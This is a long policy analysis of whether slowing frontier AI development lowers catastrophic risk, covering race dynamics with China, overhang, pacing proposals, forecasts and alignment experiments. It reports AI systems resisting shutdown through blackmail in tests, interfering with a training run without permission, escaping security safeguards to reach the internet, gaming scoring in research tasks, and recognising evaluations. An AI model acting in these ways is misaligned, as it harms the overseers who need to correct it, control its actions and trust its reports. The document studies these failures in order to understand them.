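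Carlsmith doubts that a ban on advanced AI could last for decades. Governments change and may withdraw, and research on algorithms is hard to detect from abroad. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years despite the international ban. If an AI ban collapsed before researchers had made progress on alignment, the world would be in roughly the same position as before. Carlsmith would therefore use any delay for alignment research, with AI systems doing much of the work. He also sees no good reason to be confident that humanity needs a decades-long ban to survive.

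### Rivals and the American lead

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because he thought it would let China catch up. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Collins, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). China's foreign ministry called the American companies' warnings fearmongering. If Trump is right about China, a slowdown would hardly delay the most dangerous systems, but it would change who builds them.

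In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group which includes Lifland, Larsen and Dean, estimated that China was three to six months behind the US, even though the US had about five times as much compute. Brookings, a think tank, says the best Chinese models lag by "several months or more". Anthropic believes the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do that, they would have to stop China from evading chip export controls and from distilling American models, which means training new models on their answers.

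Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead of a few months in research matters less than its lead in compute, which is about nine to one and would take China years to close. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast with equally capable AI. It could therefore use part of its lead to work on safety and then keep pace with China using only a fraction of its chips. For example, if China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, and each uses half a unit for research, the US has 8.5 units left to run AI across the economy and the military, which is 17 times what China has left.

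Parrack's argument is weaker if China pools its chips. In 2025, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. At a ratio of nine to one, China would have at most 10 percent of the world total, but a single project with all of it would have about the same share as OpenAI had in 2025.

A slower US would also slow China to some extent. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could wipe out much of the US lead overnight. Spending a few months on security might therefore preserve more of the lead than the delay would lose. Moving fast can also cause delays, as when failed training runs, forced pauses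 and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

These replies suggest that the US has room to slow down by some months, perhaps a year or two. Anyone who thinks alignment needs much longer has to explain why China would slow down too.

### When two rivals would both hold back

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if only your country rushes and 10 percent if neither does.

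Some arithmetic shows how strongly the choice depends on these figures. Let extinction be worth 0 to your country, a future it leads 1, and a future its rival leads *v*. Suppose that a future in which neither dominates is worth halfway between the last two. If the other country holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth

0.9 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2.

Holding back is better unless a country thinks a future led by its rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one it led itself (*v* below 0.11).

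If mutual restraint lowers the risk only to 30 percent, a country would choose restraint only if *v* is above 0.43. If the risk falls only to 49 percent, *v* has to be above 0.96, and almost any country would rush. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether delay makes the endpoint safer, and also on how much being first matters. Jason Furman, an economist interviewed in *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), expects being first to matter only in some areas, while AI that goes rogue would threaten everyone. If he is right, *v* is closer to 1 and restraint is more attractive.

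Carlsmith's example has a second stable outcome, in which both countries rush because each expects the other to. Pessimism about China can therefore be self-fulfilling. A government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever others do, so the first task may be to convince it that the risk is real.

### Whether an overhang would cancel the delay

The worry about an overhang has a sound basis, because chip factories keep running while AI developers pause. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. After a 12-month pause, the company has four times as much compute as when it stopped. If capability depended on compute alone, the company could immediately train the model it would otherwise have had by then. Developers would miss the intermediate stages and whatever they might have learned from them.

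But progress also depends on research, and extra compute makes up for lost research time only in part. At Parrack's rate of conversion, four times the compute makes research about twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. Take a level of capability that a company would have reached *t* years after the start of a one-year pause. If *t* is at least 1, the pause delays that level by

log₂(1 + 2^(−*t*)) years.

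The delay is seven months for the level the company would have reached after one year, four months for the two-year level, and two months for the three-year level. A pause long before dangerous systems exist would therefore delay them only slightly. The company would also do the first 12 months' worth of postponed research in about seven months, which leaves less time to notice and investigate warning shots. The calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research. A company that has paused has less capable AI to help it, so it would catch up more slowly than calculated.

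In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, searched for technologies that had stopped advancing while their inputs improved and then jumped back to their earlier trend. He found no clear case. This counts somewhat against the overhang argument that AI would make such a jump after a pause, but few technologies have stopped and restarted, and hardly any depend on an input that improves as fast as computer chips.

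The size of an overhang also depends on the policy. A cap on research compute leaves the chips in place, so a company could switch them from serving customers back to research on the day the cap ended. An agreement that limited chip production would prevent this, but researchers could still accumulate ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leading project stopped improving, a project with a tenth of its compute would need 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects progress to be slower than this during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

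wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite worry. The post argues that investment drives AI's current progress, and that a pause would scare off investors and end in an AI winter, a long period of little progress. If investors did leave, companies would buy fewer chips and the overhang would be smaller. They have less reason to leave if companies can still sell access to existing models, as most pacing proposals intend.

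### How restraint can backfire

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, but he fears that international restraint could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI systems without building any, much as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this. An international body would need to know how a new American model worked to judge whether it was safe. The US would assume that China had agents on the staff, and any leaked secrets would speed up hidden projects.

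Countries could avoid this problem by merging their AI development into one project, or one country could enforce restraint through overwhelming military strength. Either would put enormous power in a few hands. Checking that nobody was secretly working on better algorithms would also require surveillance on a scale that Carlsmith finds frightening.

He lists several other ways in which restraint could do harm:

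- Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, which might use AI to make their power permanent.
- A badly designed restriction could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.
- An overhang could suddenly confront society with AI it had not adapted to.
- People would be exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.
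- The campaign for restraint could simply fail and waste effort that could have gone into safety research.

Carlsmith assumes less danger from causes other than AI than Bostrom does. He puts the yearly death rate at 0.75 percent, or about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, while Bostrom uses 2.5 percent. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1 percent. On these figures, another year of delay must lower the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks research could easily lower the risk that much each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. For the same reason, he warns against waiting for a formal proof that AI is safe.

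### The AI 2040 plan

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence is still built, so the plan's value depends on what people do in the intervening decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that delay gives society "more time to solve the various problems that it represents".

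As Alexander describes the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that the two countries raise together.

One plan would pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Huge numbers of these systems would work on alignment inside secure data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries watched them. Once researchers were very sure that the systems were aligned, in about 2040 under the plan, people would give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence would come after that.

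The plan therefore spends much of its extra time at one chosen level of capability, where AI can do alignment research but, if the plan works, is still weak enough to contain. This resembles the late pause that Bostrom recommends, and it has the weakness that Gan's model reveals. If containment fails, the world spends years with systems that are already very dangerous.

Alexander gives several reasons not to go more slowly. International agreements often collapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous system, and that training would be undetectable under any treaty. China might also have hidden the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips, though the planners calculate that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

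That estimate is much longer than simple arithmetic suggests. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's compute would take about four years to catch up with a leader that stood still. Part of the difference is that catching up with a paused leader would not yet give the project a decisive advantage. The rest depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. One commenter on the plan's announcement attributed about 90 percent of algorithmic progress to scale and compute, which would support the longer estimate. Another expected openly published research to produce an algorithm that could run superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would not be enough.

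### Losing influence gradually

Even if such a plan worked, people could end up with little power. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, those institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Each replacement makes sense to the organisation making it, and an organisation that refuses may fall behind its competitors. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even though no single step looked dangerous.

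Slowing down doesn't answer this argument, because the argument assumes only small steps. The AI 2040 scenario shows how far the process could go during a successful slowdown. By the mid-2030s, only 8 percent of Americans do paid work. The state pays everyone a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People are very rich, but their income depends on a government that no longer needs their labour. Voters and politicians also rely on AI forecasters for advice.

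A slower transition could still help if people used the time to secure their position while they had bargaining power. Voters who still have jobs can demand a share in the ownership of AI companies, or laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Carlsmith likewise thinks restraint could give countries time to preserve checks and balances, though he is unsure whether it would reduce the concentration of power overall. Alignment research alone would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient AI can still replace the people whose work gave them influence. On this argument, the benefit of delay has to come from giving institutions time to adapt and making the change easier for society to absorb.

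### One or two years, or many

The main proposals differ greatly in how much delay they seek and what they want it for.

| Proposal | Length of delay | Who has to take part | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A year or two | Companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Alignment research on current models |
| Larsen and Dean | About a year | AI companies | Setting up a more durable regime |
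| Carlsmith | At least a few years | Ideally both the US and China | Alignment research, much of it by AI |
| AI 2040 | About ten years | The US and China, then other countries | Alignment research by contained AI, and adaptation |
| MIRI's treaty | Until AI can advance without catastrophic risk | A coalition led by the US and China | Finding a safe way to proceed |

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about what counts as success. Amodei says an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", while Lifland asks what would make the risk very small. Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent, for example, would greatly reduce it, yet hardly anyone would accept a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. But Amodei also thinks good choices can make the risk very small, and his second essay rarely mentions international coordination. So Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown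 alone would probably be enough, though he acknowledges that Amodei doesn't say this.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much today's models can teach researchers. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects a year of studying them to achieve a lot. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. A superintelligence might fail in ways that current models can't, which would limit how much researchers could learn from those models.

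People also disagree about whether anyone could tell that a model was safe enough for development to continue. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that fail a risk assessment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, replies that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure would push assessors to approve models on weak evidence. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be worse than the driver thinks. Someone who accepts this argument will want to slow AI development earlier and for longer.

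Amodei and Lifland also disagree about China. Amodei supports talks with China but rejects a pause. Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. Both men would then be left with a slowdown limited by the American lead, and their disagreement about how much researchers can learn in a year would matter a great deal.

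## Forecasts and expert estimates of how much delay buys

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities. The AI Futures Project, which simulates how fast AI would improve under different restrictions, estimates that the steps his company announced in November 2026 would gain about two to four weeks. Its forecast is the most detailed available.

Such a forecast gives the number of months a measure adds before AI reaches some level of capability, but not how much those months reduce risk. A company can gain six months and do nothing with them to make AI safer. It can also lower the risk without delaying AI by moving staff to safety work.

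### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no incident prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety work. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

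The second step is the 14-day waiting period. It applies to any model that "advances the frontier". Both steps are voluntary.

OpenAI has promised less. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, Lotz reports. This delay was a reaction to one event and set no rule for the next model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Downes (2026), in a comment also titled *People must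 remain in control of the future*, thinks this amounts to having no limits.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI developers agree on a limit measured by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. No developer would go below the agreed score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI has not bound itself to a particular score.

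Comparing companies would also take some work. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that a simple per-token comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are.

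### How the simulation works

The AI Futures Project's model simulates recursive self-improvement. An AI system's capability depends on how much compute goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that compute. In simplified form, software improves at a rate of

research effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement.

Research effort comes from human staff, AI systems and the compute they use for experiments. Software becomes harder to improve as it gets better, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If effort grows faster than this difficulty, progress accelerates. Compute limits the acceleration, since even a company with a million AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

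Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so the modellers choose a range for each one, run the model many times with different values and report the median result. The largest uncertainty about the effect of a cut in compute is how fast software is improving today. Another is how much research slows when there is less compute for experiments. The modellers estimated this by polling AI researchers, so the forecast depends partly on expert opinion.

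In a modified version of the model, a company that loses 90 percent of its research compute progresses about six times more slowly in the median case, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times.

Lifland reports delays to two milestones. The earlier is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and can automate it completely. The later is a top-expert-dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

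### Why six weeks become three days

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay is so short because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can still test new algorithms and improve existing models through post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a system that carries out tasks. When the postponed run starts in January, it can use any better methods they have found by then, which makes up for much of the lost time.

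A longer ban on new pretraining runs might have the same weakness. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite a limit on perplexity. They would still welcome such a limit, because companies could tighten it later and add rules for post-training.

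The estimate of two or three days of lost time doesn't include what the 100 transferred employees achieve. If they find and fix a serious weakness in the security around Anthropic's weights, the six weeks could lower risk considerably while hardly delaying the next model.

### Waiting periods add more

A waiting period applies to each successive model, so its effect builds up. The table gives median delays. The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock, and the others come from Lifland.

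| Waiting period | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delay is longer for later milestones because progress speeds up. While AI improves slowly, a model from two weeks ago is almost as useful to researchers as the newest one. Once AI does most of the research, two weeks can bring a large improvement, so having to work with the older model slows a company's research more.

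Gould and Bostock point out that even a wait of 60 to 90 days falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Their result is close to Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because they used the same model and assumptions. Both results would be wrong if the assumptions about today's software progress are wrong.

Lifland's estimate for the longer wait is also generous. It assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a series of small upgrades could avoid triggering it.

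annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to close this gap. A company would regularly save copies of a model during training and send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Until a fixed number of days had passed, staff could use that copy only for safety testing. The rule would apply as soon as any copy was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small upgrades would eventually add up to a new wait.

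Training could continue in the meantime. annawang decided against stopping it because a pause would give companies a reason to submit fewer copies for testing and let unused algorithms pile up. But letting training continue limits the delay, because the next model keeps improving while the current one waits.

### Compute caps compared with waiting periods

A cap on research compute would add more time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would cause a delay of about a year.

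A simple equation shows why such a deep cut gains only a year or so. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on the risk of AI takeover:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, so capping that share at 15 percent would leave it with a little under a quarter of its former research compute. If labour stayed the same, software would improve at 52 percent of its former speed. But labour here includes the work of AI systems, which also run on chips. If labour fell in the same proportion as compute, the speed would drop to 23 percent.

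Tadepalli uses the formula to argue for caps on compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli replies that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. A waiting period restricts only AI's contribution to research, so on this estimate it would miss more than half of the acceleration. A cap would limit the compute directly.

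*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different model, in which compute matters even more. It measures AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon now doubles every six months and a dangerous level is five doublings away, halving compute growth would delay that level from two and a half years away to five. But the model rules out a runaway loop in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips. Such a loop is one of the main dangers that pacing is supposed to prevent, so the model probably overestimates the delay.

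In their comparison, elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. They see so little difference that they would support whichever is more feasible. Either rule would need inspectors, because a company could break a waiting period by running its new model on unmonitored chips, just as it could hide research from a cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore wants companies to report how they use all their compute and outside auditors to check the reports.

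Each measure would also create an overhang: chips would build up under a cap, better models under a waiting period, and better algorithms under a limit on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues argue that this makes a measure harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Regulators could also lift the limit gradually to slow that progress.

### How much risk the time removes

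Estimates of risk are much less certain than estimates of delay, because a simulation of delay can at least start from measured trends in compute and software, while nobody has observed how often a year of safety research prevents a catastrophe.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety research from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, and doing most of the safety work early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without changing the date of any new capability. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

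On these figures, nearly all the benefit comes from more safety research rather than later arrival dates. The comparison depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose and on Gan's assumption that safety research works.

The size of the reduction also depends on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent, a fall of 11 points instead of 24, although the policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard in both cases. Any estimate of how many percentage points of risk a measure would remove therefore depends on how dangerous AI is assumed to be without it.

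In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gives personal estimates of the chance of AI takeover at several levels of political will.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which protects the lead of American companies | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
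| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | A few dozen employees at most, in a company that mostly ignores the danger | Hardly any | 45% |

Risk falls most between plans D and C, by 25 points, although C adds only months. The main difference is that under C the leading company starts to take the problem seriously. Going from C to B adds perhaps a year and a half and lowers risk by 7 points. Going from B to A adds about eight years and lowers risk by 6 points, or 0.75 points a year.

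That last figure is close to the point where delay stops being worthwhile, which Carlsmith puts between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Someone who gives future generations much weight would want all ten years, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might stop after two or three. Even 0.75 may be too high, because governments that signed such an agreement would also spend far more on safety, and Greenblatt's estimates don't separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the delay.

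These are one person's judgements, and Greenblatt made them before the acceleration of 2026. He estimates a 13 percent risk if the US government gains one to three years, while Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a strict domestic regime to leave a risk of about 40 percent. The scenarios don't match exactly, but the gap is too large for differences in wording to explain. People who have studied the problem closely disagree about how much danger would remain if development slowed by a factor of about three.

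Gan's estimates do little to settle this, because Gan's earlier paper relied on a worked example from Lifland and colleagues. Tadepalli's calculation likewise uses Greenblatt's formula. Most of the numbers in this debate come from a small group of researchers who read and reuse each other's work, so several similar estimates may reflect a single opinion.

### What AI researchers think of the pace

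Surveys reach far more people, but they ask a different question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, including only 5 percent who chose much slower, while 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress.

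Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of losing to a rival. Slower progress still did not win a majority. But they ran the survey in late 2023, when "the current speed" was much slower than it is now, so a researcher who was content with that pace might well want AI to slow down today.

A survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew 475 responses, mostly from academics. About 70 percent of respondents opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence until full safety and control mechanisms exist. That is a much stricter condition than a waiting period or a compute cap, so someone could reject it and still support slower development.

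The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are closer to the newest systems and gave their views after the acceleration began. But they chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree. They asked for the ability to slow down, but didn't specify a pace or estimate how much slowing down would reduce risk.

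## Experiments on whether more research time makes models safer

How much a delay would lower risk depends largely on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of additional safety research time reduces risk. Nobody has measured this directly. Doing so would require many similar AI projects, some of which gave their safety researchers an extra month, and a comparison of how often each group ended in catastrophe. Researchers can't rerun the history of AI development to make that comparison, and no AI project has yet ended in catastrophe.

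As proxies for danger, researchers have measured how much a team can improve a model's behaviour on a fixed set of tests in a given number of hours, and how often successive models misbehave in similar tests. A model that lies half as often in tests isn't necessarily half as dangerous, because a catastrophe might come from a rare failure that no test covers.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

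In the most informative experiments, AI agents do the research, which makes the hours and costs easy to count. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

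(strong model's result − weak teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak teacher's result).

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

The score of 0.97 overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit and so could tune their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new subjects, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but the second-best made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too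 small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so a better attempt might have succeeded.

That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to reduce it by retraining a small model. Each method got half an hour of training on one chip. The agents were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

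The agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. Anthropic reports that they averaged 85 percent on deception, while methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers averaged 20 percent. In all, 28 researchers took part and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

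Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the methods carried over better than those from April. They improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though even these models were small by frontier standards.

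In a test closer to what a developer might do, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same audit used to grade the result, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would persist after further training on other tasks.

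These experiments show that research can quickly improve a model's behaviour once someone has identified a failure and built a good test for it. If agents can find such a fix in 60 hours, developers don't need an extra year to find it. A long delay would matter more for failures that nobody has noticed or knows how to measure.

Humans still seem important for that kind of work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents creating benchmarks and found that human researchers still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents did no better when they started from a human's idea. Both results make sense if agents are good at finding ways to raise a score but worse at deciding what the score should measure.

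Someone also has to check that the agents are not cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In the April experiment, some agents worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

### Misbehaviour across successive models

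Anthropic has published the longest series of comparable measurements. In its best-known test, a model working as a company's agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did so in up to 96 percent of runs. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released that October, has scored zero.

The company also uses a broader automated audit. One AI model places the model being tested in invented situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges its behavior. Details of the audit have changed over time, so comparisons within a row of this table are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

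| Model | Better behaved than | Worse behaved than |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | – |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Sonnet 4.5 | – |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Most earlier Claude models; about level with Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview, slightly |
| Sonnet 5 (2026) | Sonnet 4.6 | Recent Opus and Mythos models |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Opus 5, slightly |

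The 2025 results come from *Alignment is not solved*, a post by an Anthropic researcher, and the others come from the reports Anthropic publishes with its models. Behaviour improved quickly in 2025. In 2026 it was still better than a year earlier, but a newer model was sometimes slightly worse than an older one. The pattern was similar in an outside test in which models ran a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 a step in the right direction and Fable 5 a partial step back. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with stronger safeguards.

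New tests also keep finding new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented an AI company that planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. An agent that objected to the plan could interfere with the training run. Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5, though they told the team what they had done. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank the models, and they had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5. Still, all four models came out after Anthropic had eliminated blackmail in its own test, so fixing one kind of misbehaviour had not stopped them from overriding people in another situation.

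Good scores are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures from the company's reports. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

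OpenAI has the same difficulty. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, but acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought that Astra's awareness of being tested made Apollo's results much less useful.

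Models' awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in 2025. *Alignment is not solved* describes how Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at spotting tests. The model then noticed tests less often and behaved better. If it had only been pretending to behave well, its behaviour should have got worse. Nobody has published a similar check for the latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 admits that outside evaluators, not the company's internal tests, caught recent incidents. It also raises the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

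### Time, research effort or capability

A newer model is usually more capable than its predecessor, and its developers have had more time and done more safety research. If the newer model behaves better, which of these caused the improvement matters to the case for delay. Delay can add only the improvement that comes from research, because any improvement that comes with capability will arrive whenever the capability does.

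Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* how easily gains in capability can be mistaken for gains in safety. They gave many language models a capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety results, including those from a popular test of truthfulness, rose closely with capability, though others, such as those from tests of social bias, did not. A developer could therefore report progress on the first kind of benchmark just by making its model more capable.

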